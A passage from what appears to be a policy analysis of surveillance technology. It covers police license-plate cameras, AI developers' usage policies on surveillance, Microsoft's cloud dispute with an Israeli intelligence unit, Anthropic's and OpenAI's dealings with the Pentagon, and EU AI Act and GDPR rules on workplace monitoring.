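There is still good reason to think the cameras help. A patrol robot has to deter people, and deterrence is hard to observe. When a plate reader spots a stolen car, officers learn where it was a minute ago and can go look for it. Langley says Flock detected over 20,000 stolen cars and more than 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Even if police would have found half of those cars without Flock, it would have helped them find over 10,000 more that month.

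Police have also used the cameras to search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University and for a former police officer who allegedly threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. Jared Kraham, the mayor of Binghamton, New York, credits the cameras with helping in hundreds of local investigations, including homicides and sexual assaults.

Success stories can't show how much the cameras help overall, because nobody publicizes the searches that didn't help. Researchers could compare how many crimes police solved in cities that installed cameras at different times, including cities that later removed them. The recent cancellations will make this comparison easier.

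Langley's accuracy figure, fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, counts only mistakes that somebody reported to the company. He was responding to a story about police wrongly stopping a journalist, and wrote that an officer should always confirm a plate before acting on an alert.

### Who should decide how police search

Wyden concluded in October 2025 that abuse of Flock's cameras was "not only likely but inevitable" and urged local officials to remove them. Flock replied that he had posed "a series of hypotheticals" and asserted "without support" that abuse was inevitable (Lookout Eugene-Springfield, 2025).

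Wyden is right that some abuse is inevitable. EFF's data imply about 23 million searches a year, so if one in 100,000 were improper, there would be about 230 improper searches annually. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen officers searching out of curiosity or for private reasons, as they have in other police databases. But police departments keep those databases, so the certainty of some abuse can't be enough to justify removing the cameras. That decision depends on how much abuse there is, how bad it is, and what a city would lose without the cameras.

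More broadly, Flock says that local communities and their elected officials should decide how to use the system. Langley has written that giving ICE access is a local decision, "not Flock's decision", according to an Ars Technica extract in Briefly's *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras*. Flock's communications chief told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police."

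Local governments have reached different decisions about the cameras, so a company that imposed one answer on all of them would overrule some. In August 2026 the council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using them (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). A week later Dallas rejected a proposal to end funding for 300 of its cameras (Brown, 2026, *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding*).

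The argument works less well for a shared network. Johnson County's sheriff searched cameras in Yakima, where residents can't vote him out as Johnson County's voters can. Local officials also need accurate information, but Flock gave its customers false information about its federal pilots. Even a well-informed council may lack the power to act. Binghamton's council voted to urge an end to the city's contracts, but only the mayor can terminate them, according to Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract*. Offense filtering partly helps by letting Yakima set conditions for Johnson County, but it relies on Johnson County to label its searches honestly.

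### Cancellations, laws and lawsuits in late 2026

DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras, counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or turned off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. That is less than 1% of Flock's police customers. Others may follow, including San Diego, where a council committee unanimously advanced a proposal in October to cancel the city's contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*).

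A city that cancels its Flock contract may buy from a competitor, but Stanley (2026) warns in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock* that this won't necessarily solve the privacy problems. In Illinois, for example, Giannoulias' office discovered weeks after its finding on Flock that police in Forest Park were sharing data with CBP through a Motorola Solutions system.

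More than a dozen states have laws on license-plate readers, according to Watford of the news service Stateline. In September 2026, Missouri's governor issued an executive order that requires officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and agencies to audit searches every month and delete data within 30 days unless it relates to an active investigation. Wyoming lawmakers considered a bill that would leave almost no history to search, for good or bad reasons, by requiring deletion within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law.

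Misusing plate-reader data does not always carry a criminal penalty. Police officials in San José said an officer used the data to look up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. Lartey (2026) reported in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* that the officer lost his job but faced no criminal charge, partly because California's law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate-reader data.

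Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Flock in August. In a letter published with his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), he told the company that its internal policies were "in practice, the only safeguards". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, both left-wing members of Congress, later introduced a bill to ban license-plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*.

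Courts have mostly sided with the police. The main exception is *United States v. Kyle*, in which a deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up a car because it had California plates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation", although he had seen no violation and had no evidence to investigate. Judge Sara Hill ruled that searching the database without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The next day, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San José's cameras.

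In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning. He wrote that Flock's database gives only a "snapshot" of a car's location and that he could not speculate about what it might do in future (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). One sighting is a snapshot, but the Oklahoma deputy received more than 50, so the number of cameras and the length of storage may matter more to the legal question than anything an officer types. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling.

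Plaintiffs have also sued Flock itself, filing 23 federal suits by August, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that Flock broke state law by letting federal and out-of-state agencies search data from California cameras. Flock says its customers own the data and choose who may search it. The case could test whether that arrangement protects Flock when its own software carries the data across state lines.

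## Use policies for cloud services and general AI models

Suppliers of cloud services and general AI models rely largely on acceptable-use policies because they can't remove the harmful uses of their products without losing the useful ones. The same cloud storage can hold a hospital's scans or an army's wiretaps, and the same model can summarize complaints about potholes or posts about a protest. Flock Safety, by contrast, can offer police a menu of offenses because its product mainly finds vehicles, and a robot maker can leave out the loudspeaker.

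Developers also try to build parts of these policies into their products. Klyman describes companies that remove some material from a model's training data and train the model to refuse forbidden requests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also scan requests and suspend customers who break the rules.

Refusals work best when the request itself looks harmful. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, ask how anyone could stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Surveillance often poses the same problem, since a request to list every vehicle in a photograph might come from a parking company or a stalker.

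### The current rules on surveillance and policing

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a long section on surveillance and policing. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies. Customers may not use Anthropic's model, Claude, to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence. They also may not use it to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". This ban covers old data as well as live monitoring, and its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management.

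Anthropic exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. It also exempts aggregated or anonymized analysis, journalism, and legal research by police and courts, as long as none of these serves a forbidden purpose. Under a separate exception that matters more for state customers, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions by contract to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Readers therefore can't learn from the public policy what a particular agency may do with Claude.

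OpenAI relies more on approval. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". Customers may "never" use its services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also may not predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", though "solely" leaves room for predictions that also use other evidence. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", but doesn't list them.

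Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so anyone who accepts the license can download a model and run it independently. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but has no clause on policing. It forbids collecting or inferring private information about people "unless you have obtained the right to do so in accordance with applicable law". This rule adds little where the law already lets police collect the information. Government agencies can ask Meta to permit a prohibited use, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

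Applied to the kinds of use in earlier sections, the three policies would probably give different results.

| Use of the model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city maps lived-in vehicles from street video | Probably forbids a map of single vehicles, but allows totals for a large area | Requires approval if the purpose is law enforcement; otherwise unclear | Probably allows it where the law does |
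| An employer scores drivers and cuts their pay | Requires review by a qualified person and disclosure to the driver | Requires human review; forbids inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons | Forbids unlawful discrimination and unlawful collection of personal data |
| A model steers a patrol robot among pedestrians | Requires a person who can watch the robot and stop it at any time | Has no rule specifically about robots | May forbid it as operating transportation technology or heavy machinery |

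All three companies also forbid harassment, though that rule would be as hard to apply to a patrol robot as Boston Dynamics' ban on intimidation.

The first row shows how much can depend on the size of the area counted. Under Anthropic's exemption for aggregated analysis, a city could count lived-in vehicles by district to plan for shelter beds. If the city asked for totals by block instead, a total of one would locate a single vehicle closely enough for a tow truck to find it.

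Developers can also drop the rules for a new model. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). This standard open-source license doesn't restrict what people use the model for. *The AI Kill Switch*, an article from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, criticizes the Chinese developer DeepSeek for removing a restriction on law enforcement and immigration uses from the license of its V3 model. It suggests that the omission aligns DeepSeek with Chinese authoritarians. But the omission is weak evidence of a political motive, since Meta's policy for Llama 4 has no such restriction either.

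### From Klyman's survey to later research

Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developer policies sorted their bans into 127 categories. Twenty-six policies banned disinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only 21 explicitly banned material that harms children, and only seven named surveillance. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm. But all 30 policies also banned illegal content, so a missing category doesn't always mean that the developer allowed the use.

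Open-weight developers banned slightly more uses on average, 24.5 compared with 20 for developers that kept their models closed. The policies vary so widely that the standard error of this difference is √(15.1²/18 + 13.5²/12), or about 5.3 bans, which is more than the gap of 4.5. One of Klyman's explanations, that a developer loses less from a ban it can't enforce, is plausible, but the difference is too small to need an explanation.

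A developer can change its policy on its own. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, which made partnerships with armed forces easier. Customers may also negotiate private contracts that depart from the published rules. Klyman notes that this can mislead the public about what a company allows.

Outsiders know even less about enforcement. Klyman reported in an earlier post that, of ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023, only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that developers' average transparency score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed the questions and added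 companies. They found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a ban on surveillance stops anyone.

### Hosted models and downloaded models

Suppose a contractor wants software that reads social media posts and lists people who plan to attend a protest. If the software uses a hosted model, it sends every post to the model developer's servers and gets the list back. The developer can scan this traffic, notice what the model is being used for and close the contractor's account, which would stop the software from working.

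If the contractor downloads an open-weight model, it can do the same work on its own computers, even without an internet connection. Meta states that it "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless someone sends or publishes them. Meta could declare that the contractor had lost its license, but the downloaded file would still run. Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse such work, though Henderson and Lemley say nobody has a reliable way to stop a determined user from reversing that training.

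Hosts close many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. The total covers breaches of several sets of terms, including rules about where people may use Claude, so it doesn't show how many bans concerned surveillance.

OpenAI has published a few such cases. Its February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes users, apparently in China, who had ChatGPT help debug code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. They claimed the tool searched Western social media for calls to protest and sent reports to Chinese security services. OpenAI banned the accounts, which ended ChatGPT's help with the code, but the tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, which the ban did not affect.

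In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that it suspected of links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and other people labeled high-risk. The report shows that a provider can detect people who describe their plans openly, but not how many others described a similar system as a tourism study or opened another account.

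To enforce a ban on surveillance, the host must monitor its own customers, and Klyman warns that this could lead to privacy breaches. A lawyer who uploads a client's file, for example, has good reason to want as little scanning as possible.

Developers also may not see how their hosted models are used, because many customers reach them through cloud companies, which then have to enforce the developers' rules. Klyman notes that Amazon Web Services (AWS) distributed models from seven developers, and that Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies enforced these separate policies.

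A developer that discovers a breach can sue, but Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sought damages or an injunction over its use terms. They doubt that developers would win. A license normally depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and copyright may not protect a model's weights. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and the model and its outputs can pass to people who didn't. Klyman expects most companies to comply anyway because their lawyers avoid risk. This seems right for a bank but less so for a spyware firm.

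Use restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on open models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Nearly 650,000 had a license, and about 12% of those licenses restricted how the model could be used. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for checking compliance "severely lacking". Another audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that only 0.4% of software projects passed on the terms that came with such a license. This doesn't show that the other 99.6% did anything the terms forbade, but a city that installs one of these projects may never learn that the original model's developer objected to some uses.

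### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft runs its cloud service, Azure, in its own data centers, so it can switch off a customer's account. Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli intelligence unit shows that a cloud host may know little about what it stores.

In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

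On August 6, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. They reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, used a separate, customized area of Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made daily in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a new review.

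On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's services, including cloud storage and AI. Smith wrote in the memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files, because it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

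Such records can support an accusation but rarely prove one. A customer storing a million three-minute calls a day at 16 kilobits per second, a typical rate for compressed speech, would add about 360 gigabytes daily. The bill would show that growth, but a television archive could produce the same bill. Someone who knew what was in the files had to explain the growth.

Smith thanked The Guardian and wrote that some of its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments may only partly explain why Microsoft lacked the information. A later inquiry examined whether employees at Microsoft Israel had told headquarters everything they knew about the unit's use of Azure, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. If they had not, Microsoft could have learned more from its own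 staff without opening customer files.

The shutdown came 50 days after the article. The unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use AWS instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. The unit therefore probably lost money, time and some AI tools, but there is no sign that Microsoft's decision destroyed the recordings or ended the surveillance.

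Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions, and much of the relationship continued. Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would go on. This is consistent with Microsoft's rule, which forbids mass surveillance of civilians but not sales to armies. In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

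That month the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, had left after the investigation and that Microsoft France had taken over managing the office. Microsoft also tightened its rules for work in conflict zones, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Adelson (2026) wrote in *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that for security agencies worldwide the company had promised stricter human rights checks and new ways for employees to report concerns.

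The reporting channels may help more than the checks, because the engineers who set up a security agency's storage may know what it is for even if the agency describes its plans vaguely on a form. Microsoft could also write contracts that let an independent auditor inspect specific files after a credible accusation. An intelligence agency might refuse such a clause, but Microsoft would at least learn something from the refusal before the sale.

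The dispute over data in the Netherlands continued in December 2026, when two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint there, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

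Microsoft enforced its standard terms after a customer apparently broke them. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, argued about what terms should apply.

In 2025 the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement felt that Anthropic's surveillance rules limited their work, according to a Semafor report described in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. This caused tension with the administration even though Anthropic was offering the government its tools for $1. The company reworded the law enforcement section of its usage policy that year but said in its *Usage Policy Update* that the change neither allowed nor prohibited anything new.

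In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. ConductAtlas (2026) noted that federal buyers might then face restrictions or closer scrutiny if they chose Anthropic's products.

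In a statement quoted by TechYes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. An agency might, for example, combine license-plate sightings, purchased location records and public posts. Each source could be legal to use, so a promise to obey the law might not prevent this. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough to be used in weapons without human control.

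The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either use and wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". He objected to a company dictating how the military made operational decisions. An agency can have reasons to refuse the two assurances even if it has no such plans and they would change little in practice. It might, for instance, disagree with Anthropic about what counts as mass surveillance and not want to settle the question with a supplier during an operation.

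In court, the government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is a reasonable worry for an army that depends on a model, since the supplier could withdraw it or change how it behaves. The same power lets a host enforce its use policy. But other companies that host or update models have similar power, so the argument doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The argument is stronger if it is about Anthropic's willingness to use that power, because the company had shown that it would refuse some uses.

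### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had resisted. Its agreement lets the US Department of War use its AI "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also announced three "red lines" against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. OpenAI said its approach protected against unacceptable uses better than the approach of labs that relied mainly on usage policies.

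The agreement's terms narrow those limits. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. For private information, the agreement lists existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment and foreign intelligence law, whereas Anthropic had wanted an explicit ban on mass surveillance.

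Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written with advice from a national security law expert, argues that this isn't enough because current laws have wide loopholes and the department can rewrite its own policies. OpenAI replies that the agreement protects it against such changes by explicitly referring to the existing rules. If a court reads the agreement the same way, that answers the worry about future changes, but the worry about existing loopholes remains. The post adds that the main rules on weapons are department policy and are worded too vaguely to constrain much.

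OpenAI has since published broader principles for national security work, which its November usage policies incorporate. It now defines mass domestic surveillance to include a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within its jurisdiction. It also rules out using its tools to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer people's sensitive traits and use those traits against them. These rules are clearer than a promise only to follow the law, but they might still allow a program that a government has authorized and limited in some way.

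The word "domestic" also leaves out people abroad. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applies in every country. Under OpenAI's definition, a case like Unit 8200's could depend on whether Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank are within Israel's jurisdiction, which is contested. OpenAI also considers a government's respect for human rights, so it could still turn down such a customer.

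OpenAI acknowledges that in highly sensitive settings its ability to see what customers do "may appropriately be limited". It proposes that government oversight officials monitor high-risk uses, with audit logs and software that detects misuse where the risk warrants them. This could work better than review by a distant supplier if the officials are independent and have time to check. Otherwise, OpenAI may learn of a violation from a newspaper, as Microsoft did.

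### The court rulings

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

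The California decision did not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld, because the rulings concern separate designations under separate laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic's new usage policy, which took effect in November, kept its ban on tracking people without their consent and the exception that lets the company negotiate different terms with a government.

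## Laws that tie a system to its purpose

Acceptable-use policies are private rules, but under EU law a system's purpose has legal consequences regardless of the contract. California and some American cities instead require elected officials' approval for particular uses of police equipment.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, and places few requirements on most other systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as evaluating workers, recognizing emotions and identifying people from a distance by their faces.

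Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the developer intends, including the context and conditions. The evidence is what the developer wrote in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. If a developer sells a patrol robot for locked warehouses and a customer sends it to clear a sidewalk, the customer is probably misusing it in this sense.

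Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing or examples promote them, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission would also treat high-risk uses as intended if a developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

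If Knightscope sold the K5 in Europe, its 2019 sales page about making "unwanted loiterers" leave would be evidence of the robot's intended purpose. That purpose alone would not make the K5 high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it is not listed in Annex III, which the Commission describes as exhaustive. Matching faces against a blacklist probably would make it high-risk, since Annex III includes remote biometric identification. The Act would regulate the face matching but place few requirements on a patrol past a row of tents.

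Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. Developers of other systems have no such duty.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

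Informing workers is a weaker duty than consulting them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*, the Act leaves in place any duty to consult under other EU or national law, so workers' power to object depends partly on the country. Article 86 gives people, including workers, the right to have the deployer explain what part the system played in a decision that significantly harmed them, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR.

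Under Article 25, if a deployer changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. These include writing technical documentation and having the system pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The original developer is no longer the provider of that system.

According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original developer must still give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

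This exception gives developers a reason to state limits on use, since one clear sentence in the instructions can save them a lot of work. A deployer that ignores the sentence may have to document software it did not build and cannot inspect. A careful company would probably drop the new use or buy a product made for it, but some companies may not notice that they have become providers.

The rule is also hard to apply to general AI models. The think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. A manager who asks a general chatbot to rank drivers by their safety alerts could arguably trigger Article 25 with that one request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

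### What applies now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Definitions and most bans, including the ban on emotion recognition at work | February 2, 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people about emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 25 and 26 | December 2, 2027 |
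| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The extra time lets companies prepare while officials finish the technical standards, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But until December 2027, an employer that repurposes a safety camera has no provider duties under Article 25 and no duty under Article 26 to tell its workers about it. The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86, but a worker may struggle to use it because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet.

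The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cutoff date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. An employer could argue that an older camera remains exempt when it is put to a new use, because its design has not changed.

### The ban on reading emotions at work

Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban: emotion recognition is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers are in a weak position to refuse it.

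In February 2025 the European Commission published *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explains the ban on inferring emotions at work. A car can count as a workplace, and the ban protects contractors as well as employees. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so software that judges an employee's mood from the text of emails is not covered.

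The Commission reads the exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves. The system must be strictly necessary, and the employer must consider whether something less intrusive would work. General stress monitoring and burnout detection do not qualify. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration where either creates a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines, but may not use the data to assess performance.

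### A fatigue camera that acquires new uses

Suppose a European trucking company buys a cab camera that measures how often a driver's eyes close. At first it only sounds an alarm in the cab. A year later, the company starts counting the alarms toward a score that managers use to discipline drivers. Later still, it adds software that labels drivers as angry or bored.

| What the camera does | Status under the AI Act | What the developer owes | What the trucking company owes |
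|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds an alarm for the driver | Neither banned nor high-risk | Measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | The same for its own staff |
| Feeds a disciplinary score | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | A provider's duties if it sold the camera for scoring; otherwise help for the new provider, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | A deployer's duties, including telling drivers; also a provider's duties if scoring was its own idea |
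| Infers anger or boredom | Banned now, apart from the safety exception | Must not sell it for this use | Must not use it this way |

The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the alarm is lightly regulated and doesn't need the safety exception. The Annex III part of the European Commission's draft guidelines gives a camera that alerts a drowsy driver as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

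The score changes this, even with the same camera and software. According to the draft, systematically monitoring or evaluating workers is a high-risk use whether or not it affects their pay. Systems used "purely and exclusively" for safety are exempt, but according to a footnote, fatigue measurements may count as high-risk when an employer uses them to evaluate performance. The system would still be high-risk if a manager reviewed each score. Amazon's van cameras, which both warn drivers and feed their weekly scores, would probably be high-risk too.

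The company might reply that disciplining tired drivers is itself a safety measure. That is plausible if three alarms in a night mean the driver must stop and rest, but much less so if they lower the driver's ranking a month later, when the danger has passed. To stay within the exemption, the company could keep the rest rule and delete the alarm records after each shift.

The mood software is the clearest case. A mood score for managers would break the ban. A warning that only the driver hears might qualify for the safety exception, since the company could argue that angry drivers crash more often. But the company would have to explain why records of speeding and hard braking, which show dangerous driving and don't require guessing at anyone's feelings, were not enough.

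Under the AI Act, the company may use fatigue data to discipline drivers if it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's rule against reusing safety data for performance reviews applies to emotion recognition, so it doesn't cover fatigue, which is not an emotion. Any stricter limit on how the company uses the fatigue score has to come from data protection law, which already applies.

### Purpose limitation and Amazon's French warehouses

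Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out a rule called purpose limitation. An organization must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the organization must consider how closely the original and new purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards.

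The trucking company would have trouble passing this test. It told drivers that the camera was there to wake them, and the new use could lead to their dismissal. If the company had announced both purposes at the start, purpose limitation alone would not have stopped it. The rule works best against unannounced changes of purpose. When an employer declares a harsh purpose, other parts of the GDPR matter more, including the requirement for a legal basis and data minimization, which limits data to what the stated purpose requires.

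The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, relied on those other parts when it fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. Enforcement Tracker's *Amazon France Logistique* lists data minimization, but not purpose limitation, among the rules the company broke. Workers used handheld scanners to record the movement of goods, and Amazon also used the scans to measure the workers. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024), the CNIL found that tracking scanners' inactive time was illegal and that measuring scanning speed was excessive. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for every employee.

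Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut the fine to €15 million. The court found three disputed measurements lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

| Measurement | What it recorded | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two items stored less than 1.25 seconds apart | It identified possible storage errors and did not force anyone to work faster |
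| "Idle time" | A scanner inactive for more than ten minutes | It ignored shorter pauses and did not govern legal breaks |
| "Latency time" | Scanner activity just before and after breaks | It covered only a short period |

The court upheld the finding that Amazon had kept the measurements for too long. Amazon stored all of them for 31 days and said it needed them to reassign, advise and support workers, plan their work and evaluate their performance. The court ruled that Amazon had not shown why it needed each measurement for that long. For example, a manager who moves a struggling worker to another task needs recent figures, and a monthly review could use weekly averages.

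Amazon therefore lost mainly on how long it kept the data. The court accepted that it could collect these measurements, partly because Amazon had tied the scanning-speed measurement to a narrow purpose that the court found credible. The ruling gives employers a reason to define purposes precisely, and workers a specific statement to hold them to. A regulator would still have to find out whether managers used the "machine gun" alerts only to look for misplaced goods.

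Enforcement was also slow. The CNIL inspected the warehouses in November 2019, and the court ruled just over six years later. Many of the people whose scans the CNIL examined had probably left by then.

### American laws that require approval for each use

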